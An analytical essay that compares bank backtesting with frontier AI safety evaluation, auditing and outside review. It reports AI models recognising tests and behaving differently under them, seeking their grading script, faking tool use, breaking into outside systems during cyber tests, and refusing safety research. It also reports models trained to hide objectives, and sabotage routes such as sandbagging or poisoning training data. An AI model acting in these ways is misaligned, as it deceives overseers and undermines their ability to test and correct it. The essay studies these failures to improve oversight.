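The new AI laws mostly check whether a developer kept its own promises. Bank supervisors have a test for trading models, called backtesting, that compares each day's forecast with the next day's profit or loss. This makes it much harder to satisfy with documents. The Basle (now Basel) Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from different countries, set the international rules for backtesting in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

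In the 1990s the Committee allowed banks to use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold against trading losses. A bank then has an obvious reason to prefer a model that produces low numbers. The backtest makes that choice expensive if the numbers are too low:

1. At the end of each day, the bank calculates its value-at-risk at the 99 percent level, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred.
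2. The next day, it compares that figure with what it made or lost. A loss larger than the forecast counts as an exception.
3. Every quarter, it adds up the exceptions over the past twelve months, about 250 trading days.
4. The total puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which helps to determine the bank's capital requirement.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the capital multiplier of 3 |
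|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | Nothing |
| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

Suppose a bank's value-at-risk for capital purposes is $100 million. In the green zone it must hold three times that, or $300 million. Five exceptions raise the requirement to $340 million, and ten raise it to $400 million.

### What a year of results can reveal

A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average, but the number will vary by luck. If every day has the same chance p of an exception, whatever happened on the other days, the chance of exactly k exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

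P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

For a correct model p is 0.01, so the chance of no exceptions at all is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1 percent. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent. These five figures add up to 89.2 percent, which means that a correct model still has five or more exceptions 10.8 percent of the time. For a model that covers only 98 percent of days, p is 0.02, and the same sum gives a 43.9 percent chance of staying green. The Basle Committee published these probabilities for several levels of accuracy:

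| Days the model really covers | Average exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98 percent | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97 percent | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96 percent | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95 percent | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The difference between 97 and 99 percent coverage matters for capital. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a correct value-at-risk, which covers 99 percent of days, is nearly 25 percent higher than one that covers 97 percent. No single cut-off catches most of the bad models without also catching many good ones. The Committee therefore put a yellow zone in the middle, where supervisors ask for more information before they decide.

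Repeating the test makes it more reliable. A model that covers 98 percent of days has only about a 9 percent chance of landing in the green zone three years in a row, compared with 71 percent for a correct model. But this works only if the bank keeps the same model for all three years, and JPMorgan did not.

### Weak points in the count

Banks face no penalty for a model that overstates risk. A correct model has only about a 0.05 percent chance of going three years without an exception, which is nearly as unlikely as the ten exceptions that put a bank in the red zone. Three years without an exception is therefore strong evidence that the model overstates risk, but the rules still place the bank in the green zone.

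Deliberately overstating risk adds more to a bank's capital requirement than the bank can expect to save by having fewer exceptions. If results are normally distributed, a bank would have to raise its value-at-risk by about 11 percent to halve its exceptions, and its capital requirement would rise by the same percentage. With a correct model, the extra capital required because of chance exceptions averages less than 2 percent. A bank would therefore overstate its risk only if it feared a supervisor's questions more than the cost of the extra capital, or if its model was too crude to be more accurate. In either case, a lack of exceptions would not show that the bank understood its risks.

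Crises cause a different problem because the formula assumes that one day's exception doesn't make another more likely, while market turmoil tends to last. If prices become twice as volatile while the model still relies on calmer data, value-at-risk is half what it should be. Losses then exceed it on about 12 percent of days, and the bank can expect its tenth exception after roughly four months. A modeling error that halves the estimate produces the same count in a calm market, so the backtest shows that something is wrong but not what. Backtesting is also slow. JPMorgan used the model that halved its investment office's figure for about three and a half months, so even a proper backtest might not have given a conclusive result before the losses became public.

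Banks will prefer to blame the market for exceptions, and the Committee accepts that they are sometimes right. Even in the red zone, a supervisor may respond to a major shift in markets by telling the bank to update its model quickly, although the Committee wanted this only in the most extraordinary circumstances. The allowance makes statistical sense, since ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence against a model than ten with separate causes. But it also gives the bank an excuse when its model has failed to warn it.

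The count also doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the forecast, so a loss $1 above it and a loss $1 billion above it each count as one exception. The test uses a one-day forecast, while the capital requirement in 1996 used a ten-day one. The Committee chose one day because traders change their positions so much in ten days that comparing the forecast with the result would mean little.

### Why the backtest still had force

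Paperwork has little effect on a backtest's result, because the bank must write down its forecast before the market moves and doesn't control the market. The bank does have some control over what counts as a loss, because steady fee income could hide trading losses. The Committee therefore urged banks to also compare their forecasts with the profit or loss they would have made if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged.

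The Committee also fixed the consequences in advance. It put the burden of proof on the bank, so in the yellow zone a supervisor should generally raise the capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. At JPMorgan the burden was effectively reversed, since reviewers who knew of serious faults approved the model and asked for repairs later. The head of trading also cares about capital requirements, which gives risk managers an argument that doesn't depend on their standing in the bank.

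The current version of the standard, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, is stricter in several ways. If the bank can't produce a day's forecast or result, that day counts as an exception, so the bank can't hide exceptions through poor record-keeping. The bank must compare its forecasts both with its actual results and with the results it would have had if its positions had stayed the same, and use whichever comparison gives more exceptions. The test also applies to each trading desk, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99 percent level in a year has to use the supervisors' standard formula instead of its own model.

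A desk must also show that its risk model values positions much as the system behind its reported profits does. If the two sets of daily results have a rank correlation below 0.7, the desk can no longer use its model. This comparison matters because a model that omits a risk can look accurate until that risk materialises.

Most bank models never had a test like this. The Federal Reserve and OCC let each bank set its own thresholds for outcome testing, and in their 2026 guidance they write only that adjusting a model "may be warranted" when it misses those thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank could skip its backtests without any automatic penalty.

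### How much a clean test record supports

A frontier AI model has no daily profit or loss. But a developer can run it many times, count how often it does something dangerous, and work out what the count supports. Usually the hoped-for count is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

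(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer can claim a failure rate below 1 percent after 300 clean runs, but needs about 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same reasoning for a sample of 100,000 conversations, which has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of any behaviour that occurs 0.003 percent of the time.

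The runs have to be independent and similar to real use. If a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the model does much the same thing every time, the developer has closer to 30 observations than 300, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. A low failure rate can also mean many failures. If customers give a model a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is 100 failures a day.

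Testing against outcomes is impractical for catastrophes because it requires too much data. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would take 30 million conversations without one. Banks have the same difficulty with forecasts of extreme losses. JPMorgan would have needed about 3,000 years of results to check its estimate of a loss expected once in a thousand years. The Basel backtest works because it covers only ordinary bad days, whereas safety frameworks exist mainly for events that nobody has seen.

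Developers also often replace a model within months, before it can build up a long record. But a popular AI model can produce as many conversations in seconds as a bank gets observations in a year, which is about 250. Developers can therefore have better statistics on common and fairly harmless faults than any trading desk.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas market prices don't depend on whether a bank is backtesting its model. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, traces its growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output mentioned that it might be in a test in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. In research with OpenAI from September 2025, the share rose from 2 percent to 20.6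 percent between an early and a late stage of a single experimental training run. The model also regularly searched for the script that would grade it.

Hobbhahn describes a small training run in which the model's awareness of being tested still increased, even though the researchers had removed every training example that mentioned being tested. He expects the same at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning.

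More recently, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, which would be good news, or it may only mention them less often. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy could make the awareness less visible without removing it.

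One way around this is to ask models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure how well models can detect tests when asked, which is probably better than they do unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

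Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if that changes what the model does. In one experiment that Hobbhahn describes, a model acted covertly more often after researchers deleted the passages in which it reasoned about being tested, and less often when they inserted such passages into other transcripts. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found this year that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The results may differ because the researchers studied different models, or because noticing a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Awareness can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it thinks a simulation has no consequences.

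Even so, the possibility weakens the 3/n rule considerably. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but recognises 99 percent of them as tests. If we discount those, only 300 runs remain as evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. That is the most pessimistic reading, but a developer would need evidence to rule it out.

At least one outside evaluator has acted on this worry. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. The evaluator deserves credit for refusing, but it is unclear what should happen after a refusal. If the Basel rules for missing results applied, the refusal would count against the developer.

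More realistic tests should help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model would meet in real use. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the share of test transcripts that passed as real rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mild evidence that the less convincing tests had not misled anyone about cheating.

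### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in real use

The closest thing to a bank backtest in frontier AI is an OpenAI method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that users had with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader measures how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and these rates are the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rates with the forecast.

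The method largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it identified at least 98.9 percent of the traditional tests in every category. It also labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where the rate of a disallowed kind of content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that previously caused trouble, were right in seven of the 13.

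But the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The team had announced this comparison in advance, and it reported the failure. One reason is that many of the misbehavior rates barely changed between the two models. The same forecast would be useless for a new model that behaves very differently, which is when a forecast matters most.

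The worst forecast was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A bank would blame the market for such an error, while Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between their simulation and the real product. To check this explanation, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users were asking, and most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

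The method covers ordinary chat much better than the uses that worry people most. The main study left out business customers and coding agents. In a separate experiment using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model imitated the tools an agent would use. With enough background material, a GPT-5.4 judge could hardly tell the imitation from the real thing. The method still cannot assess rare disasters, and OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* acknowledges that traditional tests are better for severe but rare risks.

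Outsiders can run a version of this test. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts for three recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. An auditor could therefore check a developer's claims about chat without seeing private data, but would learn little about agents from such old conversations.

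OpenAI's method has two of the features that make a bank backtest credible: a written forecast and a later comparison with real use. It has no fixed consequence for a bad forecast, but adding one would not be hard. Suppose a developer publishes a 90 percent range for the rate of each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before it releases a model. If the ranges are well calibrated, about two of the real rates should fall outside them, and the chance of five or more doing so is roughly 4 percent (assuming the errors are independent, which is optimistic). A regulator could accept up to four misses and treat five or more as a reason for extra safeguards on the next release. Developers would be tempted to publish very wide ranges, like a bank that overstates its value-at-risk, so the rule would also need to reward narrow ones.

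### Scoring forecasts and risk reports

Developers could also forecast the results of their own safety tests. For example, before testing a new model's cyber skills, staff would write down how many practice networks they expect it to break into. This takes little work, and they can check the forecast within days, without waiting for someone to be harmed. If they expect three and the model breaks into 14, they understand it less well than they thought, which is a good reason to slow down. But an accurate forecast shows only that staff can predict the test. If the model behaves differently in real use, both the forecast and the test will be misleading about how it behaves there.

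Risk reports are harder to score because they rest largely on expert judgement. The Federal Reserve and OCC also recommend outcome testing for bank models that rely on judgement, to find out how good the judgement is. Testing a risk report this way requires numerical probabilities. A developer that calls a risk "very low" can always respond to an incident by saying that unlikely things sometimes happen. But if it puts the chance of a model breaking into an outside system at 2 percent per quarter, comparing that estimate with its record will eventually show whether the estimate was reasonable.

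A single company's record may reveal an overly optimistic forecast too late. If the true chance of an incident is 10 percent per quarter, there is still a 43 percent chance that none occurs in two years. Pooling forecasts from several companies makes the test much faster. Six developers would produce 48 quarterly forecasts over the same two years. If the forecast chance of 2 percent is right, the probability of four or more incidents is under 2 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent, that probability is about 72 percent. A regulator could therefore find out within a couple of years whether the industry as a whole was too optimistic, but not which company was responsible.

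This would work only for fairly common incidents that somebody is sure to notice. It can't test a forecast about biological weapons, although near misses might give some indication. A company that monitors its models less will also find fewer incidents and appear to forecast better. OpenAI was not monitoring every test run when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The Basel rule on missing data suggests counting unmonitored periods against the developer.

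### Testing the auditors with planted faults

If an outcome is too rare to observe, a developer can still test the people responsible for anticipating it. Anthropic did this in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it when questioned, then asking four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the teams could examine the model's internal weights and samples of its training data. Anthropic knew the right answer because it had planted the fault, which is never true of an ordinary audit.

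Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working under realistic conditions solved the same puzzle 13 percent of the time and tended to stick with its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

One hidden objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. With the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0 percent.

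The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. It caught 87 percent of behaviours in one group of models that had learned them from written descriptions. With the same tool, it did much worse on models that had learned from examples, especially those trained more strongly not to confess. Tools for looking inside the models generally helped less than better prompts did. The investigator ignored or misread useful evidence from some tools, so giving an auditor more access doesn't guarantee a better audit.

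These detection rates let us calculate how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose we think a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden fault. If an auditor who detects 58 percent of such faults finds none, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. If the auditor detects only 13 percent, the chance falls to 8.8 percent, and we have learned very little. Without a test of this kind, a reader can't tell these two audits apart, because both auditors would report that they looked carefully and found no problem.

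The published rates probably overstate the investigators' ability. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, every model had a fault, and the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. In a real audit, nobody scores the guesses, so ten guesses about a sound model would look much like ten about a dangerous one. A fairer test would include sound models and count false alarms. However, the researchers used a small, cheap model as the investigator, and a stronger one might do better.

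Planted faults also may not closely resemble real ones. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and a fault that develops during ordinary training may be better hidden or may appear where nobody planted one. A high detection rate is therefore only weak evidence that an auditor would find a real fault, but an auditor who misses many planted faults would probably miss many real ones too.

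Banks could test their validators the same way, for instance by slipping a spreadsheet that divides by the wrong number into the models normally sent for review. Auditors, like AI models, may behave differently if they recognise a test, so a regulator that wanted to know how well auditors normally perform would have to mix faulty models with real ones without saying which were which. Because the developer would have to build a convincing faulty model and not tell its own auditor, the regulator would probably have to order such tests rather than wait for companies to volunteer.

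## Proportionality, reviewers with power and the limits of the comparison

A regulator can plant faults to test how good an auditor is. But even an excellent auditor achieves little if she spends her time on harmless systems or the company can ignore her. Banks use proportionality to direct reviewers' time and effective challenge to make people listen to them. Frontier AI needs both, though developers would have to sort their work differently from banks, and their outside reviewers so far have little power except publicity.

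### Few models, many uses

A large bank has to ration its validators' time across hundreds of models, and SR 26-2 lets it do so by materiality. A frontier developer has only a handful of important models at a time. Ranking them saves little work, because the most capable ones all need a thorough review.

The developer's problem is that one model has many uses. It may answer a student's chemistry question, write code for a customer and work for hours inside the developer's own research systems. The danger depends on who is using the model, which safeguards are on, what the model can reach and how long it acts before anyone checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until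 April 2026, it did not run them on its contractors' chats. A reviewer who asked only whether the models had such filters could have received a truthful answer and still missed the gap.

A developer could therefore sort uses instead of models. One possible ranking, from least to most dangerous, would look like this:

| Use of the same model | Safeguards | What it can reach | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|---|
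| Public chat | On | Nothing outside the conversation | Automated monitoring |
| Coding agent for a customer | On | The customer's files and tools | Limits on actions, and regular samples of its work |
| Research agent inside the developer | Partly off | Training code and unreleased models | Approval before use, and constant monitoring |
| Test of cyber skills | Off | A practice network, or the internet if someone makes a mistake | Independent check of the isolation before every batch |

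Internal use is among the more dangerous uses partly because it involves the strongest models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the speed-up came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A rule that takes effect at release would come too late to cover this internal use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. But Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company has also written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use.

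Sorting by use fails if the company is wrong about the use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found more tests with internet access that the search had missed, one of which contained a fourth incident.

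Anthropic then ran a quick scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, or just under 2 percent. This turned up no further cases of similar severity. Scanning everything quickly and then looking closely at whatever seems odd is a form of proportionality that depends less on guessing where the danger is. Banks can rarely do this with models, because a conceptual review takes a person days or weeks. However, Claude may overlook the same things as the Claude models it is checking.

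### Why a remote catastrophe still matters

A bank can set aside a small model because even a serious error in it would cost little, but an AI developer can't dismiss a possible catastrophe just because it is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pricing model has a 10 percent annual chance of costing a bank $1 million, and an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm is $100,000 a year for the pricing model and $100 million a year for the AI model.

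The current bank rules would partly hide this difference. SR 26-2 concerns financial consequences, and a company can't lose more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion that counted only its own losses would calculate an average loss of $10 million a year, a tenth of the real average harm. Federal Reserve examiners now generally need a "significant probability" of harm before they issue a formal finding, and a 1 in 10,000 chance would hardly qualify. A bank can monitor an immaterial model and reclassify it as material if its losses start to grow, but a catastrophe may not begin with small losses.

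The estimate may also be wrong. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 5 percent chance that the safety argument behind the estimate is mistaken and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is mistaken, so a reviewer should spend most of her time checking the argument.

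Taken too far, this reasoning would justify endless work on any imaginable disaster. Anthropic avoids that by naming specific routes to catastrophe. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in early 2026, considers eight ways the model might act on its own to create the conditions for one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades the reasoning on each route and finds significant problems with the reasoning on three: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. A developer short of time could start with those.

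Anthropic also lists the claims that must hold for its verdict to cover later models. These claims work like the triggers some banks use for lower-tier models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because Claude might have more opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and they are the best public record of outside challenge to a frontier developer. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside METR's review and an internal one.

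METR read an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but had two main objections to the report's argument. First, Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals. Second, Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do by itself, apart from a small survey of its own employees.

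Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded power-seeking, and METR at first had a significant objection to how the company presented the results. METR downgraded the objection after Anthropic privately shared more results and explained that people had checked the 4 percent of tasks on which the scan had failed. In March, METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report after their discussions.

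METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's updated review took account of Anthropic's planned changes but reached the same verdict on the evidence.

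METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because by the time of the reviews the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. With only the report's evidence on automated research, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use before the release, so a reviewer with the power to hold the release might well have told it to wait.

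In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

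The earlier reviews mainly improved documents. The November finding should affect a decision, because it concerns a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised new safety measures and a report on where the company stands against that policy. If Anthropic changes what it does because of METR's finding, this will be the clearest case so far of effective challenge from outside. If it instead changes the threshold again, which it had already updated by August, it will look more like the banks that changed a measure once it began to restrain them.

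### Skilled reviewers are scarce

METR's record suggests that competent outsiders exist. METR found the miscounted survey answer, and one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. Later, one person from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research did the same together at OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*. The companies' own staff had presumably been looking for such weaknesses too.

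However, there are few such people. METR has struggled to hire researchers despite ample funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. AI companies also need these researchers and can probably pay them more.

Even the best reviewers of AI systems work with immature methods, whereas a bank validator checking a mortgage model can draw on decades of defaults and textbooks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that researchers can learn much from test results beyond the settings in which they tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says that testing systems of several agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess." Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports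 that METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times during the work.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to models. This is better than the arrangement for New York's bias auditors, whose clients pay them. But the developers still choose METR, and it can't do this work without their cooperation.

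Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work, and Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads it. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture may still do good work, but if it finds something embarrassing, it has its other business with Anthropic to lose as well as the audit fee.

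Government testers have no such commercial interest. Leading developers agreed in 2023 to let what is now the UK AI Security Institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had honoured the agreement by June 2024, whereas OpenAI had shared models after launch but it was unclear whether it had given access before. The institute has found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, and it has reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during a cyber test. But the 2023 agreement was voluntary, so the institute could not require access to a model or delay its release.

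### Who can delay a release and who can publish dissent

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

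Ten days later Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, which Mowshowitz examines in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they are Transluce, which will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The terms vary a good deal:

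| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of the company's risk staff, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | No veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
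| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz calls the OpenAI agreements worthwhile but well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had asked to investigate internal incidents, but its first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run.

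None of the announced terms lets an evaluator delay a release, and that power stays inside the companies. OpenAI proposed giving individual leaders a veto over training runs, and thezvi reports that Anthropic's policy gives senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in major advances in capability.

Publication is therefore the outsiders' main source of influence, so redactions matter more than they would at a bank. A bank examiner's findings are normally secret, but the examiner can order the bank to act on them. When METR published its November findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others to go faster. He may be right, but outsiders can't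 tell whether a given redaction protects the public or Anthropic. This work began before the embedding agreement, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the narrower redactions it has now promised. METR's Ajeya Cotra was at least free to say that, from her reading, the company had already crossed its threshold, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports.

A developer can also decline to invite a critical evaluator back. The engagements at OpenAI last weeks or months, which makes this easy to do without explanation. One proposal in the talks was to stop evaluators from working at two developers at once. That would reduce leaks but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

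Employees who talk to evaluators risk even more. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, as one of the two says, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever their contracts allow. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

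Developers could give evaluators more standing without a law requiring it. For instance, a company could appoint an evaluator for a fixed three-year term and let the evaluator delay any release for ten days while the board considers a written objection. The board could still go ahead, but it would have to do so openly, which nobody at JPMorgan had to do in 2012.

### Pressure to find faults and pressure to pass

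Independence and standing do not guarantee fair reviews, because reviewers have interests of their own. Hughes (2019), who has worked on both sides of bank validation, writes in *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport* that a validator who finds nothing may worry that people won't take the review seriously, so she looks for something to criticise. If the model is terrible, she may hesitate to say so, because the client will resent or ignore the report and the builders may lose their jobs. Hughes once led an outside team that settled a dispute over a model between a bank's developers and its validators. The validators had failed the model on the usual statistical tests, but his team passed it, arguing that many of those tests were not relevant to such an unusual problem.

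METR's reviews are consistent with both kinds of pressure. Each has found faults but agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict. A reviewer that wanted to look rigorous without losing its access would produce this pattern, but so would an honest reviewer if the models were fairly safe and companies were still learning to write the reports. METR's November finding makes the first explanation less plausible, because it was awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public. METR may also have reasons to find danger. It recently raised commitments of about $71 million to study AI risks, and its donors might lose interest if it kept reporting little to worry about.

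Planted faults would help here, because an evaluator could prove its skill without criticising a sound model. Hughes suggests another remedy, having two teams build rival models and the losing team validate the winning model. Nobody will train a second frontier model for this purpose, but two evaluators could answer the same question separately from the same evidence, and readers could see where they differed. OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different subject, so for now there will be little to compare.

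### Is AI oversight too thin for this warning?
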